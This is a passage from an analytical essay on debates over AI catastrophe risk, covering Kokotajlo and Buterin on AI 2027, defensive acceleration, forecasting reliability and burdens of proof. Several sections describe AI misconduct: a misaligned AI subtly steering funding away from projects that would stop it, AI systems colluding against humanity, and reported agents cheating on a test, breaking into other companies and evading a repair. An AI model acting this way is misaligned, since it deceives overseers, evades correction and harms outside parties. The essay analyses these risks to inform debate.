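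Tom Davidson, a researcher commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thinks people might notice if the AI left out a protective project. OpenBrain's employees could ask human experts for the 50 most promising projects and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, they would have a reason to distrust it. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Experts often disagree about priorities, so a neglected project wouldn't prove much. He compares this to OpenAI today, which could do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, though few people conclude from this that the company is evil.

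Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with trustworthy superintelligent AI could prepare for any particular attack and quickly put countermeasures in place, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. He thinks less powerful systems can perhaps have bad goals without causing disaster, but the most powerful ones at any time must be trustworthy. Surviving the first attack is also not enough. If France protected its power grid against every hacker, it would still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

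Both men agree that the number of leading companies matters. Lifland tells AXRP that if there were several, people could probably use one company's AI to watch for rogue systems from another. But if all the systems had bad goals, they might cooperate against humanity. In the Kokotajlo discussion, Davidson responds to a similar worry by suggesting that people could offer one of the systems a deal to betray the others. Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the US president removes potential defenders by shutting down five trailing companies' projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Buterin's argument is a good reason to be wary of such mergers, and Kokotajlo agrees with him that a single dominant AI isn't the only way forward.

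They disagree more about when people would need the defences. The deaths come in 2030, so Buterin assumes the defenders can use everything AI has invented by then. But Lifland thinks that by the end of 2027, people in the story have lost their last realistic chance to take back control. A cure for ageing in 2029 shows how much medicine has improved, but by then the AI decides who gets what. To change the outcome, people would need defences, or AI systems they could trust, about two years earlier.

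Kokotajlo therefore challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario. It would start with protective work that people could begin now, identify where events depart from *AI 2027*, and explain why the misaligned AI systems then fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds and distributes the protective tools. In the original timeline, nobody has the skill to build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might be working to undermine anyone who tries. Kokotajlo said he hoped he was wrong, and conceded that real events would be messier than his story and that slower progress would leave more room for defence.

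This challenge is fair, because a list of possible defences leaves open who would pay for them or install them. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, has published a scenario about decentralised and defensive progress by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who consulted Buterin among others. But the institute presents it as an alternative to futures with short timelines or centralised control, and Kokotajlo wanted to know how defence could succeed in a future that has both. Still, the lack of a rival scenario doesn't prove that defence would fail, and Kokotajlo's own scenario is also one guess among many.

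### When defence arrives late

Attack and defence could improve equally fast and people could still be in danger, because a defence protects nobody until somebody installs it. Suppose that both double in strength every year, that attackers use new methods at once, and that a new defence takes two years to reach the homes, hospitals and power stations that need it. Today's attacks then meet defences designed two years ago, which are two doublings behind. If both sides double every *d* years and defence takes *L* years to install, attack is ahead by a factor of

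2^(*L*/*d*).

People may still be safe, since defenders may have the easier job. Suppose they are safe as long as attack is less than ten times as advanced as defence. The table shows how far ahead attack is with a two-year delay, and the longest delay that would keep people safe.

| Both sides double every | Attack is ahead by a factor of | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 6.6 years |
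| 1 year | 4 | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 16 | 20 months |
| 3 months | 256 | 10 months |

Attack's relative lead stays constant as long as the doubling time does. The danger comes when progress speeds up. Suppose both sides have doubled every year for a long time and then begin to double every three months. The delay is still two years, so people go on installing defences from the slow period while attackers already use the new methods. Attack starts out four times ahead, passes the limit of ten after about five months, and is 256 times ahead after two years, even though defensive research has kept pace throughout.

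Buterin can reply that faster AI would also shorten the delay. If the delay fell from two years to six months, attack would still be only four times ahead. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in people's buildings. That is plausible for work that robots can do, but some delays depend on laws and people's willingness to cooperate. Even in *AI 2027*, new medicines pass through the US drug regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)" speed.

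Attackers face delays too, and only the difference between their delay and the defenders' matters. To survive without people, an AI needs factories and power stations, which take time to build. This is why Davidson thinks a defender six months behind the leader would be fine, though Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too much. In the simple model, a six-month lead makes attack four times stronger if abilities double every three months, but only about 1.4 times stronger if they double every year. So their disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve. In *AI 2027* it takes nine months to get from superhuman programming to general superintelligence, whereas Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate in 2026 was two years.

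In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky doubts that people build defences in advance at all. After some chatbot users developed delusions during long conversations, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of their delusions. He pointed out that even the COVID-19 pandemic didn't lead governments to end gain-of-function research, let alone invest heavily in preventing the next disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more recent example, since OpenAI had a monitoring system but wasn't running it on the agents involved.

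The company in that case had more expertise and money than almost any other defender, which suggests that a hospital or a small water company would take longer. But one failure can't show how far defenders lag behind attackers in general. To measure that, researchers would have to record how long criminals take to start using a new AI ability after it appears, and how long ordinary organisations take to install protection against it. Defenders can also get a head start if a company gives them a new system before releasing it to the public.

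### If anyone could destroy a city

*AI 2027* has one main attacker, whereas the vulnerable world hypothesis, from a 2019 paper by Bostrom, concerns a world that may have thousands of them. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance. If physics had allowed people to make them at home from sand and a microwave oven, cities might not have survived.

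The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, governments can't reliably prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and some people would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million would use a home-made nuclear bomb, that is 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

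One remedy Bostrom discusses in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is almost perfect policing. In an extreme version, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device that constantly uploads sound and video for computers to inspect. He didn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he said that the reasons against such measures might outweigh the reasons for them. Critics still object that the argument gives too little weight to liberty and to technology that protects people without surveillance.

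Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), an essay on defensive technology, mainly objects that a central authority can itself be dangerous. He says that governments paid for research that may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though the origin of the virus is still disputed, and that the World Health Organization was very slow to accept that the disease spread through the air. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he adds that a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and use it against people. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, that is, make targets harder to damage instead of trying to catch every attacker.

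Kokotajlo replies that this isn't always possible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it would be impractical for everyone to wear body armour all day. He suggests judging each danger separately. Cleaner air protects people well because it slows every outbreak, including those the authorities don't foresee, but protective measures would be nearly useless against a home-made nuclear bomb. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland raises the more exotic possibility that superintelligent systems could find a way to destroy the whole world at once, and he expects the risk of such discoveries to require much stronger global rules.

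Whether liberty is compatible with safety therefore depends on which technologies turn out to be possible. Nobody controls that, but people can choose which ones to develop first. Bostrom himself had proposed in 2002 speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development.

### Speeding up defence first

Buterin's version of this idea is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, describes Buterin's position as a synthesis of ideas that people often think conflict. Buterin wants faster technological progress, but with a preference for technologies that are better for protection than for attack and that don't concentrate power. He thinks easier defence helps prevent that concentration, because small democratic communities can look after themselves where defence is easy,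 as in mountainous Switzerland, while people who are easy to attack need a strong protector, who may then rule them permanently.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Two earlier outbreaks never spread far because people detected them early in waste water. This time scientists sequence the virus quickly, and within a day people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months without anyone ordering a lockdown. In the simple model, *L* is tiny because people installed the equipment years before they needed it.

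This takes decades, and Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his earlier writing came from people who think there may be only a few years. If superintelligence arrives that soon, they argue, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and governments must also slow down the bad ones. He first proposes legal liability, under which the people who use, supply or develop an AI system would have to pay for the damage it causes. The owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe might have to pay too. That last rule would give every hospital and power company a reason to install defences early, though it seems harsh on the victims of a hack.

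If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would be valid for every chip or none, so nobody could keep only a favoured company's chips running. Consumer laptops would be exempt. Buterin worries most about armed forces, because governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

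In the simple model, such a pause is useful even if nobody invents anything during it. With a two-year delay, a two-year halt in progress would let people finish installing every defence they already knew about, and attackers would lose their lead. But the pause would have to stop progress in attack everywhere, not only in public products, because a military programme that kept going would add to its lead during those two years.

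Buterin, a techno-optimist, and Kokotajlo, known for a famous catastrophe scenario, are closer than their exchange might suggest. Buterin says it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal and not a prediction in their introduction to a podcast interview with him, which covers how the United States and China could agree to slow down. Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, so he relies more on such an agreement, while Buterin relies more on protective technology.

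Other techno-optimists want AI to advance quickly without anyone choosing which uses come first. One of them, Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationist" movement, debated Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) on whether people can or should steer AI progress. The choice is easy for air filters, which can't be used to start a pandemic, but much harder for AI itself.

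### Can safe AI be separated from dangerous AI?

In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches an early model to write programs and use the web on its own also makes it a good hacker. Its knowledge of biology could help a terrorist. The scenario is fiction, but this overlap between useful and dangerous skills is realistic, because a system that understands how a program works can usually work out how to break it. A government that tried to fund only defensive AI might therefore end up funding offensive AI too.

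Buterin suggests instead dividing AI by how independently it acts. For now, he wants developers to build tools that respond to their users and to avoid systems that pursue long projects alone. Later, brain-computer interfaces might let people keep up with their machines. The Foresight Institute has also published a scenario to explore whether controllable, tool-like AI could provide many of the benefits people expect from more independent systems.

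This division addresses the fear that an AI will act on goals of its own. It does less about malicious users, because a criminal can do harm with an obedient tool. It is also hard to maintain, because customers want to hand over whole projects, and a company whose AI has to ask for approval at every step will lose business to one whose AI can finish the job without asking.

If people can't separate the abilities, they can still decide who gets them and when. A bug-finding AI helps defenders most if the people who maintain important software have it for several months before anyone else. That favours a cautious release, but Buterin also fears a world where only one company or government has the best systems. For that reason, he thinks hostility to open AI models, which anyone can download and run, is becoming more dangerous, and Kokotajlo agrees. One commenter on their exchange points out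 that users already remove the safeguards from such models. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, another set of scenarios, says that open models encourage innovation and prevent concentrations of power but need strong defences against misuse. A developer could give defenders early access and publish the model afterwards, but the head start would help only those who used it to install their defences.

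## What counts as evidence when nobody can predict?

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about a future that neither can observe, so each can only tell a story and give reasons to find it plausible. Cowen thinks people should put little trust in any such story, whether it ends well or badly.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

In his Marginal Revolution post, Cowen argues that people can predict the immediate effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting the later ones. Gutenberg's contemporaries did not foresee that printing would make the scientific revolution possible, or that it would spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People at the start of the fossil fuel era knew just as little about what was coming. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, including that AI destroys humanity.

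He also has an explanation for why intelligent people argue themselves into fear. Destroying is easier than creating, and a story of destruction is easier to tell because a single disaster is enough to end it. A story in which society holds together has to include millions of people adjusting to one another in ways nobody planned. Someone in 1800 could easily have described how a city of ten million people would starve, but would have struggled to imagine the refrigerated lorries and supermarkets that feed one today. A person who spends years thinking about AI may therefore come up with more and more ways for it to go wrong, and mistake the number of scenarios for evidence of danger.

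This is a good reason to distrust one's imagination, but it doesn't determine how large the correction should be. Car crashes are easy to describe and also common. Cowen's premise even gives the other side some support. If destroying is easier than creating, a technology that makes people better at both could actually be dangerous.

Cowen supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. But he doesn't think fears of existential risk should stop anyone from building AI, mainly because he believes the current period of calm is ending anyway.

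### Does ignorance make anyone safe?

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is arguing that because nobody has any idea how something will turn out, it will turn out fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring that they couldn't say what would happen next.

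He gives an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors looked for studies showing that the new coronavirus could pass between people, found none, and told the public that there was no evidence it could. They also had no evidence that it couldn't, but they treated that claim as the default, and it turned out to be false.

The accusation is not entirely fair to Cowen, who never says that AI is sure to be safe. He calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other future, and relies on a separate argument about the end of the calm to conclude that people should go ahead with AI. Alexander doesn't address that argument, but he is right that agnosticism alone doesn't support going ahead. Alexander, whose own estimate is 33%, also complains that Cowen never says whether "distant" means 1% or 33%.

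Cowen's warning about detailed scenarios still holds despite this criticism, and it applies to optimistic ones too. Someone who takes it seriously should doubt both *AI 2027* and Buterin's account of how people stop a pandemic in 2042.

### A hundred outcomes or two?

Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely is true, but it is little evidence about how likely extinction is. Any particular five-card poker hand has a chance of about 1 in 2.6 million, yet the chance of being dealt at least a pair is roughly one half, because more than a million different hands contain one. Likewise, "AI kills everyone" covers a great many different scenarios.

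Astral Codex Ten uses the example of an alien ship to show how listing possibilities can mislead. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium for their reactor, or the ship might be an empty wreck. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the chance of that seems to be 1%. If they think of another hundred harmless possibilities, it seems to fall to 0.5%, although they have learned nothing about the ship.

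The opposite mistake is to say that AI will either destroy humanity or not, and that the chance is therefore 50%. Alexander comes close to this when he says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is a nonsense question, "are bloxors greeblic?" The rule can produce inconsistent probabilities when applied to several statements. Suppose someone gives 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". At most one of these can be true, but the probabilities add up to 150%. Alexander doesn't use the rule for his own estimate of AI risk, which he says he reached after a lot of thought.

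Counting possible futures, however many there are, is not evidence of how likely each one is, because nothing makes them equally likely in the way that shuffling makes poker hands equally likely. The survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe have a similar problem. Adding a fifth story to their four can halve the 6.25% risk in the earlier example to about 3%. But this works only if the fifth has an even chance of working when the other four have failed, and adding it to the list is no evidence that it does.

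Even people who agree on the list can combine their doubts differently. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplied a chain of uncertain probabilities and got a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

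Bates's way of presenting the result leaves out the average risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. Then we probably live in a low-risk world, but people who have to decide before they find out face an average risk of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6%. Bates's presentation is useful for deciding whether to do more research, because it shows how much people could learn, but the average matters more when deciding on a launch that nobody can take back.

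### Inventions or successor species?

Alexander gives two sets of past cases that suggest opposite estimates of the risk. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also says that a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

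Laplace's rule of succession turns such records into rough probabilities. If something has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the rule estimates its chance next time as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a hundred harmless inventions this gives 1/102, or about 1%. For twelve fatal successions out of twelve it gives 13/14, or about 93%. Someone who finds both comparisons partly convincing could take a weighted average:

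| Weight on the comparison with successor species | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47% |

Both sides can accept every fact behind this table and still differ by a factor of more than twenty, because the weight is a judgment about what kind of thing AI is. Neither comparison is very good. AI differs from earlier inventions because none of them could make plans, and a civilisation that had invented something fatal would not have survived to list it. The comparison with early human species is also poor, because *Homo habilis* did not design its successor or test it first, and researchers still argue about why those species disappeared.

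Still, the choice of reference class isn't arbitrary, because we can ask what caused the outcome in past cases and whether AI shares that cause. The comparison with aircraft is reasonable for faults that appear early, but much weaker for a fault that a system hides. For someone who worries mainly that terrorists will use obedient AI, the history of weapons is more relevant.

### Can anyone test a theory of doom?

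A theory is falsifiable if some observation could show that it is wrong. In a November 2025 essay, Mechanize argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fails this standard. Mechanize asks what the theory implies about the systems that exist now, without demanding that they produce a hostile superintelligence, and says that they explain each new observation afterwards without having predicted it. Mechanize also compares their method to theology, because they reason at length about immensely powerful beings that nobody has seen.

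Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what it wants, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Mechanize replies with the example of an office worker who brings in home-made cookies. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This is a good point about unsupported suspicions, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because people know a great deal about the motives of colleagues who bake. If a company had trained the worker for years to seem generous, the cookies would be weaker evidence of kindness.

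A reader signing as S.K. gives another reason for caution in a passage-by-passage response to the essay. No current model could survive without people to run its computers, so even a hostile one would have nothing to gain from killing everyone. If that is right, both theories predict that we would have seen no such plots so far.

Some defenders of the risk argument generalise this, saying that a pessimist and an optimist may expect exactly the same events until the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If so, no observation before then can favour one over the other, and it is unfair to call only the pessimist's theory untestable. The reply is correct in this narrow sense, but it doesn't make pessimism more likely to be true, and it doesn't apply when the two theories imply different probabilities for something observable.

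Suppose someone gives the theory of doom a 20% chance of being true. A serious attack by AI agents in the next year has a 10% chance if that theory is true, and a 1% chance if the optimistic theory is true. An attack would raise the probability of the theory of doom to about 71%, and a year without one would lower it to about 18.5%. That drop is small, but it has to occur, because if an attack would be evidence for a theory, the absence of an attack must be evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat blackmail by a chatbot as support for their view, so they should treat each year of good behaviour as a little evidence against it. Likewise, Mechanize relies on good behaviour as evidence, so it should count serious misbehaviour against its own view.

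Critics also think that someone who is very confident about an outcome should be able to make some unusual predictions about the events leading to it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next week. MIRI's defenders answer that the outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the steps. A chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves. That is true, but the player knows this from thousands of earlier games, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligence.

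The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom a participant quotes in The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science*, put most weight on "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions". By that standard, a theory doesn't have to be refutable at every moment, but at some point it has to risk being wrong about something its rivals don't expect. This seems a fair demand to make of MIRI in particular, because its stated objective is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

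An argument about future systems can still be useful without data. A commenter on a forum copy of Mechanize's essay argues that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss it as artificial, even though the experiment was only meant to show that the behaviour was possible. The complaint is justified, but showing that something is possible does not support the stronger claim, made by Yudkowsky and Soares, that it is almost certain.

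### How the predictions have fared

Both sides have made predictions that people can now check, at least roughly. Yudkowsky did so in a 2021 argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to improve more steadily than Yudkowsky did. In October of that year, Yudkowsky noted "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). Two weeks later, he thought that EfficientZero, a program for learning Atari video games, might contradict that view outright. They also gave odds on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

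| Prediction | Who made it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will win Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky (at least 16%), Christiano (about 8%) | AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| Developers will notice faults and patch them | Mechanize | True of many faults, but OpenAI missed warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Future dangers will resemble present faults, such as cheating on tasks | Mechanize | OpenAI's agents broke in while trying to cheat on a test |
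| Persistent systems will treat repairs as obstacles | MIRI | The same agents got around a repair within days |
| An AI will outdo the best programmers by March 2027 | *AI 2027* | Not yet due |

Yudkowsky gave the Olympiad result roughly twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours him by about two to one. That is modest evidence about the speed of progress and almost none about whether AI will kill people. *AI 2027* takes a bigger risk of being wrong by giving dates, but a wrong forecast for March would count only slightly against its authors, because their median estimates were later.

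MIRI's record also has a large gap. Mechanize points out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that systems this good at conversation and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. The optimists have missed things too. They can say they expected cheating, but an essay that called bad behaviour rare gave readers little reason to expect hundreds of agents to work together to attack another company.

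The break-in settles less of the dispute than either side might hope, because both expected capable systems to cheat. A trend would be more informative, and companies could provide one by publishing how often each new model works around controls in situations unlike its training. If the rate keeps falling as models become more capable, that would support Mechanize's faith in patching, while a rising rate would support MIRI's warning. MIRI could reply that a cautious system would behave well to avoid detection, but it would then have to admit that a falling rate is weak evidence and that its own confidence comes from theory.

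Betting is another way to make people commit to their predictions. A participant in the forum discussion of the Mechanize essay offers to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of powerful AI or its supposed consequences. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so such bets have to be about dates or earlier events. They can show who understands the pace of AI, but not who is right about its eventual outcome.

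### Three routes to a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. Their 2024 article in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examines three ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident by induction from the records of similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by only 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried comparing it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or lose control of it.

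A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model of how the world works. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids. They use thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI. People have guessed how much computing power a human-level system needs by comparing it with a brain, but even a correct guess wouldn't tell them whether they could control the system.

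That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The reasons people gave were mostly speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

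Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trusting the forecasters with the best records, because ordinary records are almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

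This goes too far. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, about five would happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Almost certainly none will happen, and the exaggeration will be obvious. So people can test this skill by asking enough questions about rare events. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right to doubt that someone who is good at predicting rare floods and bank failures is also good at predicting the end of humanity.

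Techno-optimists suspect that estimates of existential risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. These are plausible sources of bias, but nobody has measured their effect. Techno-optimists who work for AI companies may be biased in the opposite direction.

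### Can policy do without the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay in their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), Aryeh Englander objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would raise it. He also thinks a good policy should do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

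A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a country would lose 1 unit by adopting a restriction that halves its risk of losing 1,000 units. The restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% risk of losing 1,000 units saves 1 unit on average. A minister who rejects the restriction while calling the risk unknowable is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. That may be correct, but the public can't examine the judgment if nobody states it.

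Stating it doesn't make it reliable, however. In the earlier example using Binder's formula, people should launch once the transition risk falls below 2%. The tournament's forecasts were about extinction by 2100, not about one launch, but they can serve as rough inputs. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would then mean launching now. The experts' median of 3% would mean waiting eight or nine years, and a forecast of 12% would mean waiting about 36. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should let such a decision depend on which group of volunteers it asked.

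A better use of the formula is to find the 2% threshold first and then ask whether anyone has good grounds for putting the risk on one side of it. Often nobody will, but some measures are useful on either side, such as requiring companies to report break-ins by their systems, and governments can adopt those without settling how large the risk is. This approach gives no answer for measures like a long pause, which are sensible at some levels of risk and wasteful at others.

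Another comment on the AI as Normal Technology essay raises the problem that AI risk has no clean baseline. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, and then work out how much a deflection programme would help. Nobody can do this cleanly for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who gives a risk of 10% might be assuming that governments do nothing, continue as they are, or act on the forecast itself. Two people who both say 10% may therefore disagree about whether a new law would help, so forecasters should always state their assumptions.

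### Why informed people disagree

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks capable scientists disagree so much about artificial superintelligence because they differ in how much it takes to convince them and in how comfortable they are with simple models. He considers the disagreement sincere rather than self-interested, since many people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and the sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone.

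He draws a parallel with the early study of climate change. Around 1900, Svante Arrhenius believed burning coal would warm the Earth, while Knut Ångström thought extra carbon dioxide would make little difference. Both relied on simplified pictures of the atmosphere. Satisfactory models came only in the 1950s and 1960s, and consensus only in the 1980s and 1990s. The dispute was about data and physics, so better measurements could settle it.

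Researchers can investigate parts of the AI dispute by measuring whether capable models cheat more than weak ones, how long hospitals take to install new software, and whether safety methods that work on one model also work on the next. Nielsen doubts that measurement will settle everything, because a superintelligent system might do something decisive that no human could have predicted.

The rest of the dispute is about which past cases AI resembles, and new data may not help with that, because two people could agree on every detail of the history and still choose different comparisons. Nielsen accepts that people have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they appeared, and that for every case like leaded petrol there are thousands of inventions whose early problems they largely overcame. A techno-optimist sees AI as the next case in that series. Nielsen compares it with sudden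 breaks that surprised the experts, such as the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off.

Nielsen expects that AI will soon bring great benefits and that people will solve many of its problems along the way, so those who worry about extinction will mostly "keep seeming wrong". He may be right, but a theory that predicts it will seem wrong deserves caution, because it gives its supporters a reason to ignore contrary evidence. Techno-optimists are similarly tempted to treat every accident that people survive as proof that the usual method works.

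One way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart is to ask both people in advance what they would conclude from a particular result. If a techno-optimist says a steady rise in attacks by AI agents would change her mind, and her opponent says a steady fall would change his, they are arguing about data and can wait for it. If each would explain away the unwelcome result, they disagree about the reference class. Such disagreements may be common. According to AI as Normal Technology, a follow-up study to the tournament traced many of the forecasters' disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

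## Who has to prove what?

When evidence can't settle a dispute, the outcome may depend on the burden of proof, a rule for who must supply evidence and what happens if they don't. In a criminal trial the prosecutor bears this burden, so the defendant goes free if the prosecutor presents no evidence. Many techno-optimists think that people who want to restrict AI should have to show that it is dangerous, while many in the risk community think that companies should have to show that it is safe. The two sides are arguing about several questions, though their positions sound like opposite answers to one.

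### Three burdens

Building safety raises similar questions. If someone phones to report smoke, firefighters go and look on almost no evidence, even though many such calls are false alarms. Officials who want to evict people from an old block of flats need a lot of evidence that it is dangerous. A developer who wants tenants to move into a new tower has to show an inspector that it is sound, and can't just point out that nobody has proved it will fall. People don't usually see these different requirements as inconsistent.

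With AI, people have to decide whether a danger deserves attention, whether it justifies a restriction, and whether a particular system is safe enough to deploy. They often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Evidence that AI might cause extinction is a reason to study the danger, but a worldwide ban needs a much stronger case because its downsides would be far greater than those of a study. A critic who finds the case for a ban weak has not shown that researchers should stop studying the danger.

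Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, puts the burden of proof on different sides in different cases. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate published by the podcaster Liron Shapira, he took the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously without waiting for an attack, and he had worked on rules that make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. But he put a "high burden of proof" on anyone who wants a government agency to approve general AI models. He also thinks a company should be free to release a new technology unless it acts recklessly or with gross negligence, which leaves the people it harms to prove their case in court.

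Someone could agree with Ball about restrictions on research and still demand evidence of safety before a company sells the result. That position is reasonable for products that can do harm only after they go on sale, but less so for AI, which can do harm earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies while OpenAI was still testing them.

### Rules for caution

The best-known cautious rule is the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, sums it up as avoiding steps that create a risk of harm until someone has shown they are safe. Under a weak version, governments may act against a threat of serious or irreversible damage before scientists are certain. The strong version, which he describes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, covers lesser threats too and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

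Taken literally, the strong version is extreme, because nobody can prove that an activity will do no harm. A government that followed it might block a project with an expected net benefit of $10 million because of a 1% chance of $1 million in environmental damage, an expected loss of only $10,000.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a more modest rule: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas in which one kind of error is worse than the other, which justifies unequal burdens of proof. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

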